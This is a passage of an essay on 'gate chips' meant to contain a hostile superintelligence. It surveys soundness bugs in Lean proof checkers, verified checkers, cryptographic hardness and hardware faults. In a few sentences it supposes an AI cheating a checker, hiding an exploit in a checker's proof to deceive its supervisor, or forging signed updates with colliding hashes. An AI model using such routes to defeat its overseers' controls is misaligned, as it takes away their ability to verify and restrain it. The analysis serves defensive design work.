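One of the three bugs was in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. For example, it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that had passed the test and treated everything in a group as equal, so its result for a and c depended on which pairs it had checked before. Treating a and c as equal was correct, but other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same result each time. A crafted input used the discrepancy to produce a type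 whose rules were inconsistent with each other. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

Another bug let people extract data from proofs. Lean must prevent this because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so extracting data from them could let someone prove that two different numbers are the same. The protection relied on a kernel test for whether an expression was a statement. When the test got stuck, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which switched off the protection. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

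The last of the three was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every Lean program. The runtime counts the references to each object so it can reuse the object's memory once the count reaches zero. It kept this count in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its maximum, make the runtime release an object that was still in use, and turn the corrupted memory into a proof of "false". Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

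Lean (2026) stressed in its September release notes that all three attacks need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. They therefore matter for a gate chip, which checks only proofs from untrusted sources.

The critics' argument about averages also applies to software. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the old arrangement worked for many years and that very few soundness bugs were found. Then, between July 22 and August 21, Lean's developers closed at least five routes to a false proof. These came to light because people had begun to search the code with capable models, not because the code had become worse. Breitner also notes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to. The danger from a model that would rather cheat than write a hard proof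 was therefore still theoretical in December, but that is little reassurance for hardware meant to restrain a hostile superintelligence.

### Small kernels or many kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thought Lean's design had made the trouble more likely, and he made two criticisms of it in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026).

One of Paulson's criticisms of Lean is that its kernel does too much. In set theory and in simple type theory, the logic behind Isabelle and its relatives, users construct recursive types and functions from a few basic principles. He calls this work "like breaking rocks", but a mistake in it cannot create a contradiction, because the kernel checks the construction like any other proof. Lean instead builds such types into the kernel, where a mistake can create a contradiction. Paulson adds that several soundness bugs in Rocq,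 another proof assistant with a similar logic, came from the kernel's handling of recursive functions and pattern matching.

Paulson also criticizes proof objects, the complete proofs that Lean stores so that other programs can recheck them. In the older design he prefers, the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so nobody needs to store the proof. He compares proof objects to a spare car that you tow everywhere, which turns out not to work when your own car breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

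De Moura in effect replied two days later in his postmortem. He argued that the false Collatz proof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs, so independent checking still works if people keep both programs up to date. Lean's developers had made a stronger claim in June, writing in slides (Lean, 2026) that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone".

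The bug hunt supported both men. Nanoda rejected the proofs that exploited the faulty grouping of equal expressions. Paulson had not seen a case of this sort, although this one came from people looking for bugs, not from a false theorem in circulation. But nanoda accepted the proof that extracted data from a statement, and that required no elaborate combination of unrelated bugs. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can make the same mistake.

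A second checker, like a second chip, also helps less against an attacker than against accidents. Suppose an attacker needs a month to find a usable bug in each checker. If both bugs can go into the same proof, as they did in July, the attacker needs about two months. The second checker then only doubles the attacker's work, whereas the chance of two independent accidents is the product of their separate chances. The second checker helps much more if the bugs cannot be combined, but the chip's owner cannot know in advance whether the remaining bugs can be.

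For a gate chip, Paulson is right about small kernels and wrong about proof objects. In the design he prefers, a submitted proof is a program that calls the kernel's rules, so the chip would have to run one untrusted program to decide whether another is safe to run. A stored proof is inert data that the chip can copy into protected memory and read line by line. The proof format can also be simpler than Lean's. Breitner wrote a tool that constructs every kind of type declaration Lean allows from five basic types and proves the rules those declarations obey. This is roughly the kind of construction Paulson recommends, and it also caught both exploits of the faulty grouping.

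### The code underneath the checker

The reference-count bug could have defeated even a kernel with no bugs, because it was in code that the kernel runs on. Gopinathan had found a weakness of the same kind in April. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on his blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original.

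Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, to hide that the code was verified, and told a Claude agent to attack it. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 exploit files by hand, modelled on known flaws in other compression software. In 105,823,818 executions it found no memory errors in the Lean application code. It called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

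It did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the library's ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs at all. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean up to then. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, including 24 for a header. Machine addition wraps around, as in Necula and Lee's example, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a file of any length into them, overwriting whatever memory lies beyond.

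The proofs about lean-zip remained true because they concern the program as Lean's logic defines it and assume that the runtime carries out that definition. An overflow like this is an ordinary security hole in a compression tool, but in a proof checker it could let the contents of a submitted file overwrite the memory that holds the verdict.

Arithmetic is another weak point, because Lean uses an outside library called GMP to calculate with large numbers. In August, Lean's developers began requiring a newer version of GMP because bugs in older ones could, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results. They also capped the size of the numbers the kernel will compute, partly to keep GMP within its most heavily used range.

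Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits described a related mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It affected a function that extracts part of a text. By the function's logical definition, a request for one byte at an astronomically large position returns the empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Anyone who used both could prove that an empty text is not empty, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's Last Theorem. This was not a kernel bug. Lean lets users prove a statement by running compiled code, but it lists doing so as an extra axiom, so a careful reader of the proof would notice. A gate chip should not allow that axiom. However, the chip's checker is also compiled code, and a mismatch of this kind inside it would not show up in any list of axioms.

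### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner thought the real remedy was a verified checker, one that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Carneiro had been working on one, lean4lean, for years but had not finished it. Because lean4lean copies the official kernel's treatment of declared types, it had the Collatz bug too. De Moura noted that Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part of the soundness proof.

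At the end of July, Breitner first tried something less ambitious, a checker that justifies every step it takes within a simple system of set theory. This would justify each individual verdict without proving the checker correct in general. The prototype handled a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up.

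His next attempt produced con-leche, which de Moura (2026) presented in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the checker and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each Lean type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type corresponds to a member of the set. The type "false" corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of "false", that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members.

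Con-leche, which is verified, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel for the same work.

The proof still requires trust in several things. It assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. It covers con-leche as written in Lean, but not the compiler, the runtime or the large-number arithmetic, which could still go wrong. The proof was also checked by the official Lean kernel, which has a recent history of bugs.

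Breitner addressed much of the compiler and runtime risk by building con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron still depends on the Rust compiler and on Aeneas representing Rust correctly. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's compiler or runtime shares a bug with Rust's, so a proof that passes both con-leche and con-ron is well protected against that kind of failure. An attacker would have to corrupt two different compiled programs with one file. Pairing con-leche with con-ron is better than pairing Lean's kernel with nanoda, because proofs have removed the logical mistakes that con-leche and con-ron might have shared.

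The apparent circularity of relying on the official kernel is less worrying because the proof about con-leche is one fixed text, which people can recheck at leisure with as many other checkers as they like. A gate chip, by contrast, faces an endless stream of proofs from an adversary. The risk would come from the proof's author. If Claude had wanted to deceive Breitner, it could in principle have hidden an exploit in the proof, like the one in Kumar's disproof. Anyone who builds a gate chip to contain a more capable AI should therefore finish and recheck the checker's proof before that AI has any part in the work.

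The new checkers soon had a serious test when, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) lists the results of the first day's checks. Nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 threads, and the newest version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict, because the proof used one kind of type that they didn't yet support. This is the right way for a checker to fail, although on a gate chip it would inconvenience an honest user.

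A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, and by then con-ron had accepted it too. The statement cites the proofs about con-leche and con-ron in answer to anyone who suspects that Alpöge's proof exploits a flaw in Lean's logic. It also notes that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files. A gate chip would also need to work on an inert export rather than on the source files.

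### Checkers verified down to machine code

Con-leche and con-ron still need a trusted compiler. Some earlier projects removed it, for simpler logics than Lean's.

Jared Davis built Milawa, a theorem prover for a logic of recursive functions, with a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. He and Magnus Myreen proved that the logic is sound, that the kernel follows it, and that a Lisp runtime in x86 machine code executes the kernel correctly. Together these results show that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on that Lisp. They wrote the proofs in HOL4, a proof assistant with a stronger logic than Milawa's, so Gödel's theorem did not rule out a soundness proof.

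Candle is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for people who care most about soundness. Its developers proved that every theorem it outputs is valid in higher-order logic, and they used CakeML's verified compiler to extend that proof to the machine code. They did the proof in HOL4, which uses essentially the same logic as Candle, so they had to add an assumption about set theory, much as Breitner did.

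Carneiro's Metamath Zero began with the same goal and a simpler design. Its proof format lets a very small program check proofs in time roughly proportional to their length. Carneiro also wrote a formal description of the x86 instruction set, so that he could state and prove in the system's own language that the checker's machine code is correct.

| Checker | Lowest level that the proof covers | Software that users still have to trust |
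|---|---|---|
| con-leche | Lean source code | Lean's compiler, runtime and large-number arithmetic |
| con-ron | Rust source code | The Rust compiler and libraries, and Aeneas's account of Rust |
| Milawa | x86 machine code | The operating system and the code that reads input |
| Candle | Machine code for several processors | The operating system and the code that reads input |

The proofs for Milawa and Candle do not go below the instruction set. Of the seven layers of a gate chip's guarantee, they cover the checker and the compiler but do not extend to the circuit.

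### What is left for an attacker who only submits proofs

The difficult parts of a checker for a gate chip exist, though none of these systems is a finished one. The seL4 proofs use higher-order logic, as Candle does, so a checker like Candle would be strong enough to verify an operating-system kernel, and the chip does not need Lean's logic. The chip could also run without an operating system, and its owners could make the code that reads input small enough to verify along with everything else.

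Verifying a proof checker never ends in certainty, because whatever verifies the checker must itself be verified, and so on forever. This is a long-standing objection, but each step in these projects replaced a larger thing to trust with a smaller one, or with one that many people can examine independently. The remaining assumptions are that a well-studied logic is consistent and that a description of the processor's instructions is accurate.

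Proponents of gate chips have the stronger argument here, though they would not have had it with the checkers most people used in July 2026. Those checkers had bugs that AI models could find in weeks, and a more capable attacker would presumably have found them faster. If a checker is verified down to machine code, the verified code has no programming mistakes to exploit. An attacker who can only send files would have to find a contradiction in the logic or an input that makes the processor do something its description rules out. Engineers have made some progress towards preventing the second by verifying processors as well.

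## Whether cryptography holds against any intelligence

A gate chip can check proofs without cryptography, but it needs cryptography to tell its owners' updates from an impostor's. Supporters of the idea often claim both that no intelligence can prove a falsehood and that none can guess a strong key. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a cryptographically protected rule enforcer between an AI and the machines it controls. They argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cipher only by trying every key, provided that the hardness assumptions hold and no key leaks. The number of keys can be calculated, but for nearly every cipher in use, the claim that no faster attack exists is a conjecture.

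### Trying every key

A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^77. Wang and colleagues imagine that each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core, 3 GHz processor, and that each core tests one key per clock cycle:

> 8 × 10^9 people × 128 cores × 3 × 10^9 keys per second ≈ 3 × 10^21 keys per second

On average, the search finds the right key halfway through, after about 1.9 × 10^55 seconds, or 6 × 10^47 years. If an AI made all these processors a trillion trillion times faster, the search would still take 6 × 10^23 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

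Trying every key would also take too much energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space, this is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. Even if testing a key erased only one bit, instead of the thousands a real test erases, testing half the keys would take 1.5 × 10^54 joules, roughly what 12 billion stars like the Sun give off in their whole lives.

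The energy argument has a loophole, because Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information, and a computer could in principle avoid such steps. A quantum computer also needs fewer trials. Grover's algorithm finds a 256-bit key in about 2.7 × 10^38 steps, which at a billion steps a second takes 8 × 10^21 years. Dividing the work among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster. In 1997 Bennett and three co-authors published a proof that no quantum algorithm, even one designed by a superintelligence, can do substantially better if it can only test keys.

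But an attacker can do more than try keys, since the designs of modern ciphers are public. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, yet newspaper readers solve such puzzles by noticing which letters are common. The owner of a 2048-bit RSA key publishes the product of two secret primes. Trying every possible divisor could take about 2^1024 divisions, but the best known factoring method needs roughly 2^112 steps, and a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would need only billions. The number of keys therefore gives only an upper limit on the work an attacker has to do.

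It also doesn't cover keys that nobody chose at random. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint, of the title of an unpublished paper, so that he could later prove he had known it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Michael DeBono used two AI models to recover the title by guessing every plausible wording. This worked without any flaw in the hash function because there were few plausible titles.

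### One-way functions and what a reduction proves

Most modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. More precisely, f is one-way if, given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, no feasible algorithm can find any input that produces f(x), except with negligible probability. Cryptographers believe that SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits, behaves this way, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

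A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Suppose P equals NP, and someone wants a 256-bit x with f(x) = y, where f is easy to compute. "Is there such an x that begins with 0?" is an NP question, because a proposed x can be checked by computing f(x). A fast algorithm could therefore answer it, and 256 questions of this kind, each fixing one more bit, would give all of x, so f would not be one-way.

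Cryptographers deal with the missing proof by building on as few assumptions as possible. A security reduction shows that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some problem that people believe to be hard. Leslie Lamport's signature scheme of 1979 has one of the simplest. The owner of the scheme picks 512 random numbers, two for each bit of a 256-bit digest (the hash of the message), and publishes f of each number. To sign, the owner reveals one number per bit, the first of the pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can apply f to the revealed numbers and compare. The reduction runs as follows:

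1. Suppose a forger who has seen one signature can sign a different digest with probability ε.
2. Someone who wants to invert f at a value y picks 511 numbers, computes a public key from them, and puts y in the remaining place, chosen at random.
3. The forger asks for one signature. With probability 1/2, signing doesn't require the missing number.
4. The forged digest differs from the signed one in at least one of 256 bits. With probability at least 1/256, one of those bits is the bit where y sits, and then the forgery includes an input that f maps to y.

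This inverts f with probability at least ε/512. So if nobody can invert f with probability above δ in about the same time, nobody can forge with probability above 512δ. This implication holds for attackers of any intelligence, but nobody has proved that such attackers can't invert f.

### Schemes that assume nothing about hardness

Some schemes don't need a one-way function. The one-time pad encrypts each bit of a message with its own random key bit, flipping the message bit if the key bit is 1. An eavesdropper who sees 1011 learns only that the message has four bits, because each of the sixteen possible messages matches exactly one of the sixteen equally likely keys. Even unlimited computing power would reveal nothing more. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that any cipher this strong needs at least as much key as message. Users must also never reuse the key. Soviet agencies reused keys in the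 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of their messages.

Authentication is much cheaper. Let p be the prime 2^127 − 1, and let the sender and receiver share two random secret numbers below p, called a and b. The sender attaches to message m the tag

> t = a × m + b (mod p)

An attacker who sees m and t and wants to substitute another message must supply the new message's tag. For each tag the attacker might try, exactly one value of a fits both that tag and the observed m and t, and all values of a are equally likely. The forgery therefore succeeds with probability 1/p, about one in 10^38, however clever the attacker is. For a long message, the sender cuts it into L blocks and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial in a, which raises the maximum probability of forgery to L/p. A one-gigabyte update has about 67 million blocks of 15 bytes, so this probability is at most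 4 × 10^-31. A thousand updates, each with fresh numbers, use 32 kilobytes of key.

A gate chip's owners could easily manage that, but the chip would have to hold the same secret key as they do, and anyone who extracted it could write updates that the chip would accept. With a signature scheme, the chip holds only a public key. One-time authentication therefore removes a hardness assumption but adds the physical assumption that the chip can keep its key secret.

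### Surprises without AI

SIKE was a post-quantum scheme, designed to resist quantum computers, that used maps between elliptic curves. Cryptographers had studied the underlying idea since 2011, and in July 2022 NIST, the American standards agency, advanced SIKE to a further round of evaluation. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key in about an hour on one ordinary processor core, using a version of SIKE meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher. To agree on a key, the two parties had to publish how their secret maps act on certain points, and the attack used a theorem from 1997 to recover the key from that information.

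For eleven years, experts missed an attack whose main ingredient was already in print. A mind that knew all of mathematics and could try every connection might have seen it at once. This precedent weakens any argument that a hardness assumption is safe from greater intelligence because people have failed to break it.

In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations with small random errors in them. Variants of this problem underlie the main post-quantum standards. Within eight days, two researchers had independently found a flaw in one step, and Chen said he couldn't repair it. The standards were not broken, but for about a week experts could not say whether the algorithm worked.

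Some published reductions have also been flawed. A 1994 proof about OAEP, a way of padding messages for RSA encryption, had a gap that Victor Shoup found in 2001. The encryption mode OCB2 had a published security proof and became an international standard, but in 2018 cryptographers forged messages with it. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that the term "provable security" is too strong. Defenders such as Oded Goldreich replied that errors in some proofs are not a reason to reject the method.

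Goldreich's reply works for OAEP and OCB2, where a proof checker would have stopped at the faulty step, but not for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. A 2002 proof about SSH's encryption was correct, but its model assumed that each message arrived whole. In 2008 researchers delivered messages in small pieces, watched when the connection closed, and used this to work out bits of the hidden text.

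### What AI has done to ciphers

Programmers can repair a coding mistake without changing the cipher, but a flaw in the cipher's mathematics affects every correct implementation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model first found coding mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries and, by July 2026, had also found weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

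An AI model found a flaw in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that two years of expert review had missed. For the smallest test version, recovering a key went from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

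The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Claude made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs an impractical amount of chosen data and doesn't work on the full cipher. AES is more than 25 years old and held up much better than HAWK, which is some evidence that schemes that have survived long scrutiny tend to be harder to break.

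On November 30 Anthropic published a more important result about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which much post-quantum cryptography depends. To save space, NIST's standards for key exchange and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time, apart from polynomial factors, as

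> n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the degree, or size, of each structured component and k is the number of components. For fixed k this grows far more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k to get more security, and the running time gets much worse as k grows. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions. For now, trying every 256-bit key would be quicker.

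So the standards still hold, although the general assumption behind them has failed. Aaronson wrote that these structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improved attack will work at the sizes in use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to change nothing yet, because a hasty switch is more likely to cause harm than the attack.

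Anthropic also said that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured schemes, and asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. Such reports would be useful because a strong model's failure to find an attack is better evidence about a hardness assumption than another decade in which few people look, though a stronger model might still find one.

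Many flaws lie between the mathematics and the code. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to test published constructions and found eight that fail at their stated settings or fall short of their stated claims. In one commitment scheme, which should bind a person to a single message, the same commitment can be opened to any message. In each case the flaw was one level above the hardness assumption, so the scheme failed even though the underlying problem remained hard.

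The OpenVM flaw was a coding mistake. OpenVM produces short cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Its library for pairings, an operation on elliptic curves, had to check whether a certain product equals one. The last step of that calculation removes some harmless factors but takes a lot of computation. To save work, the library let the prover supply a correction factor, but it didn't check that this factor was harmless, so a cheating prover could make any false equation pass the check. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI auditor found the mistake after more than nine hours of scanning. The proving system itself was sound, and OpenVM's developers fixed the library.

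Letting a gate chip accept short proofs of this kind would weaken its guarantee too much to be worthwhile, even though they are much quicker to check than formal proofs. If the logic is consistent, a program that breaks a "this never happens" rule has no valid formal proof that it obeys the rule, but it can still have a valid short cryptographic proof, which is only assumed to be too hard to find. The chip's central guarantee would then depend on a hardness assumption as well.

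The public record may also be incomplete. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, three American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Despite its headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that no AI company has publicly announced breaking RSA. A few days earlier, *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) had said that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians.

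### Why the great proofs of 2026 broke no ciphers

AI models proved several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, but a proof doesn't make a method of breaking ciphers faster, even if it explains why the method works. For example, RSA depends on prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis says that primes are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians expected. An attacker with a factoring method that works only if the hypothesis is true didn't need a proof to use it. They could have run it years ago and multiplied the factors to check the answer.

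In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes two of the results that OpenAI released in October. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers is NP-hard, or as hard as any problem in NP. This gives an attacker no algorithm. L = BPL means that random choices add no power to computations with very little memory. Computer scientists already knew how to solve every problem in BPL in polynomial time, so the theorem doesn't add to the problems an attacker can solve efficiently.

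Another October result comes closer to cryptography. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, in the worst case, the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true grows exponentially with its number of variables. OpenAI's model refuted it with a faster algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm starts to differ from trying every possibility at about 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is a larger formula than any computer could store. CIRG mentions that researchers have since used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, but these too are improvements in how the work grows as the problem gets very large.

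P versus NP is still open. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the problem about circuits that only add and multiply. Researchers had regarded this version as a warm-up for P versus NP since the 1970s. Two days later, Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, found that a public project using 117 AI agents had produced no proof of P ≠ NP itself.

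Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that ciphers are safe. It would show that some instances of some problems are hard, but a cipher is safe only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what mathematicians knew. In one, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so ciphers fail even though P ≠ NP. In another, which he called Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. These definitions all describe how difficulty grows with input size, so none directly settles how hard it is to invert SHA-256.

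### What a gate chip needs

Digital signatures are still possible in Minicrypt. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build them, so a chip that only checks proofs and accepts signed updates doesn't need factoring, elliptic-curve problems or lattice problems to be hard. Lamport's scheme needs little more than a one-way function. Each of its keys can safely sign only once, but Ralph Merkle showed how to combine many keys. The owners hash the one-time public keys in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single 32-byte value remains, and the chip stores only that value.

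For 1,024 updates, the tree has ten levels. Each signature contains 256 revealed numbers, the 256 public values for the numbers that stay secret, and ten hashes that link the key to the top of the tree. At 32 bytes each, these total 16,704 bytes, which is tiny for an update. The owners must never use the same one-time key twice, so they have to record which keys they have used. If they can't be sure of avoiding reuse, they can use NIST's SLH-DSA standard, which needs no such record and has signatures of about 8 to 50 kilobytes. With either scheme, the chip mostly hashes and compares, so its code is a good candidate for its own proof.

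Past failures of hash functions have usually been collisions, where two inputs have the same hash. Researchers found a collision in MD5 in 2004, and since then anyone has been able to produce more with little computation, but nobody has found a practical way to invert MD5. An attacker would have to invert the hash to learn a secret number in Lamport's scheme, so that part of the scheme would probably have survived even with MD5.

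The digest is more exposed. An AI that helps write an update could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same digest, have the owners sign the harmless one, and send the chip the other. For a strong 256-bit hash this takes about 2^128 trials, which is still out of reach, but this kind of attack broke MD5. The owners can prevent it by hashing the update together with random data chosen after the text is final, so the AI can't find a matching pair in advance.

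| Job | Tool | Unproved hardness assumption | What the chip must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check proofs | None | None | Nothing secret |
| Accept updates | Hash-based signature | The hash function resists inversion and substitution | A public value that outsiders cannot replace |
| Accept updates | One-time authentication | None | A secret key, with a fresh part for each update |
| Prove its identity from afar | Hash-based signature | The hash function resists inversion and substitution | A private key, and a record of used keys if the scheme needs one |
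| Receive secret programs | One-time pad | None | A secret key as long as the programs |
| Receive secret programs | AES-256 with a key installed in advance | AES has no practical shortcut | A short secret key |

Hash-based signatures would therefore suffice for updates, and the owners could reduce the remaining risk by requiring two signatures, one built on SHA-2 and one on SHA-3, which have very different internal designs. A forger would have to defeat both, so the owners would need to assume only that at least one of these well-studied functions has no practical shortcut. A superintelligence that found a shortcut in each could still forge an update. CIRG recommends the same kind of combination for encryption.

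## Whether the chip computes what its design says

The proofs about Candle end at a description of the processor's instructions. Below that, a chip can go wrong because its design contains an error, because the factory made something other than the design, or because a correctly made chip malfunctions while it runs. Engineers have run into all three, and each time they had to give up an assumption about hardware.

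### Design errors and verified processors

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, got inconsistent results while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. He traced the trouble to the division circuit of Intel's new Pentium processor. The circuit worked out a quotient one digit at a time and looked up each digit in a table, and five of the entries it could reach held 0 instead of 2. As a result, the Pentium calculated

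> 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33374

when the correct answer is 1.33382.

Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would give a wrong answer and that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. But anyone who divided the two numbers above got a wrong answer every time. The error was in every Pentium of that design, so people could search for more such numbers on their own machines. Intel eventually offered free replacements and set aside $475 million to pay for them.

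After that, manufacturers were willing to pay for proofs. AMD had outside specialists prove its next division routine correct with a theorem prover, and Intel hired specialists of its own. Intel's engineers reported that by 2009 proofs had largely replaced testing for the part of the Core i7 that does the calculations. Arithmetic is well suited to proof because its specification is short. For division, the result must be the exact quotient, correctly rounded. Much of the rest of a processor is harder to specify. In 2024 the security firm IOActive disclosed Sinkclose, a flaw in how AMD's processors protect their most privileged mode. The flaw had been in the company's chips since 2006.

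In 2019, the CakeML researchers presented a small processor called Silver. They proved that its whole circuit carries out Silver's instructions correctly and that CakeML's compiler produces correct code for it. Together, these results give a single theorem that the circuit, if it starts in the right state, runs a compiled program and produces the output that the program's source text prescribes. They did this for a proof checker, among other programs, so the central part of a gate chip already has such a theorem.

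The theorem covers the processor only down to its Verilog code, Verilog being a language for describing circuits. The researchers generated this code from the logical description with a tool that proves each translation correct, which rules out mistakes like Cohn's swapped lines. Commercial software then turned the Verilog into settings for an FPGA, a chip whose wiring customers configure after manufacture. The theorem assumes that this software, the FPGA and the memory all work, and in particular that the memory returns whatever the processor last stored there. Andreas Lööw, one of the researchers, later verified a further step, from Verilog to a list of connected logic cells. More steps could be verified in this way, but no proof can cover the last one, from a text to a piece of silicon.

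### Chips that pass their tests and still miscompute

In *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), Google engineers reported "mercurial" processor cores, which had passed the manufacturer's tests and ran within their specified limits but occasionally computed wrong results with no error message. Slashdot relayed an example from Peter Hochschild, one of the engineers, of a core that encrypted data wrongly in a way that only the same core could undo. A check run on that core would have found nothing wrong. At Meta, a faulty core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. A program took this for a file's size, concluded that the file was empty, and left its contents out of a database.

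This is silent data corruption, and it is more common than engineers used to think. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 of the 5,000 silently miscompute. Across eleven kinds of machine, that number ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better. Mitra and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound because their own tests miss some bad chips. Meta (2025) also puts the rate at about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for older bit flips from cosmic rays and similar causes.

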